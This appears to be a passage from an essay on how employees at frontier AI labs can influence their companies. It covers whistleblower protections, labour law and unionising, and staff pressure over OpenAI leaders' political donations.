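Employees asked for more in June 2024, in the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to AI for Less Suffering's summary, they wanted companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, create an anonymous reporting process, and let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about a risk after every other process has failed. This last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could wrongly believe that the other processes have failed and publish something dangerous.

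Federal labour law offers a different kind of protection, which Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. An employer may not fire two or more employees for acting together over their working conditions, which the law calls "concerted activity", even if they have no formal union. Staffing on the safety team and the automation of researchers' own jobs could both count as working conditions. The end of the world probably doesn't count, because it would be no worse for employees than for everybody else.

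The protection has gaps. A company may hire permanent replacements for strikers, and staff who strike over something unrelated to their jobs can lose their protection. The law also excludes supervisors, probably including many of the senior researchers with the most influence. Alexander thinks the gaps matter less at a frontier lab than in a coffee shop, since a company that needs a dozen particular researchers will want to negotiate with them even if the law doesn't protect them.

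Alexander also suggests a way around the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose OpenAI's managers want a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, and say that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse as well. Then neither group's refusal would give the other's employer an advantage, though Meta or a Chinese company might still go ahead. He admits that such a deal could be borderline legal.

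An employee who acts alone has to be more careful. Alexander warns that after a leak, some companies check how often each person opened the document, because someone agonising over whether to leak it tends to reread it. He recommends Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice.

### Has staff pressure changed anything?

The clearest case so far concerns election money. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs to clarify the company's links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't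 being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. That was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given to the other side, so it mattered more as a protest than as campaign money.

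The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told staff in the autumn he had no plans to pay it, because the group had become "so much of a distraction". Drawing on internal messages, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) credits the staff for this decision in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. The order of events fits his account, though Brockman was also facing criticism from outside the company. The staff's victory was limited, because Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and in October was spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress. One of its operatives had also described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", which is hard to reconcile with the company's June post.

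Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted in May to form a union, the first at a frontier lab. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that they weren't asking for higher pay. Some wanted to prevent a deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work, but Google made the deal anyway.

The staff's effect on safety itself is harder to judge. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, after employees had spent weeks urging executives to be more careful. But the executives were also responding to the Hugging Face attack, alarmed politicians and the reaction to Coxon. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its evaluators. Staff who press the company to keep its promise will be asking for something specific that it has already agreed to, which should be easier to win than a pause.

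Wiblin thinks companies listen because they are afraid that their researchers will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. This gives researchers power only while the company needs them, and Lovely points out that the researchers are working hard to make themselves unnecessary. A strike that would stop a lab today might barely slow it once its models do most of the research. Employees who wait for clearer signs of danger before objecting could find that their objections no longer hurt the company much.
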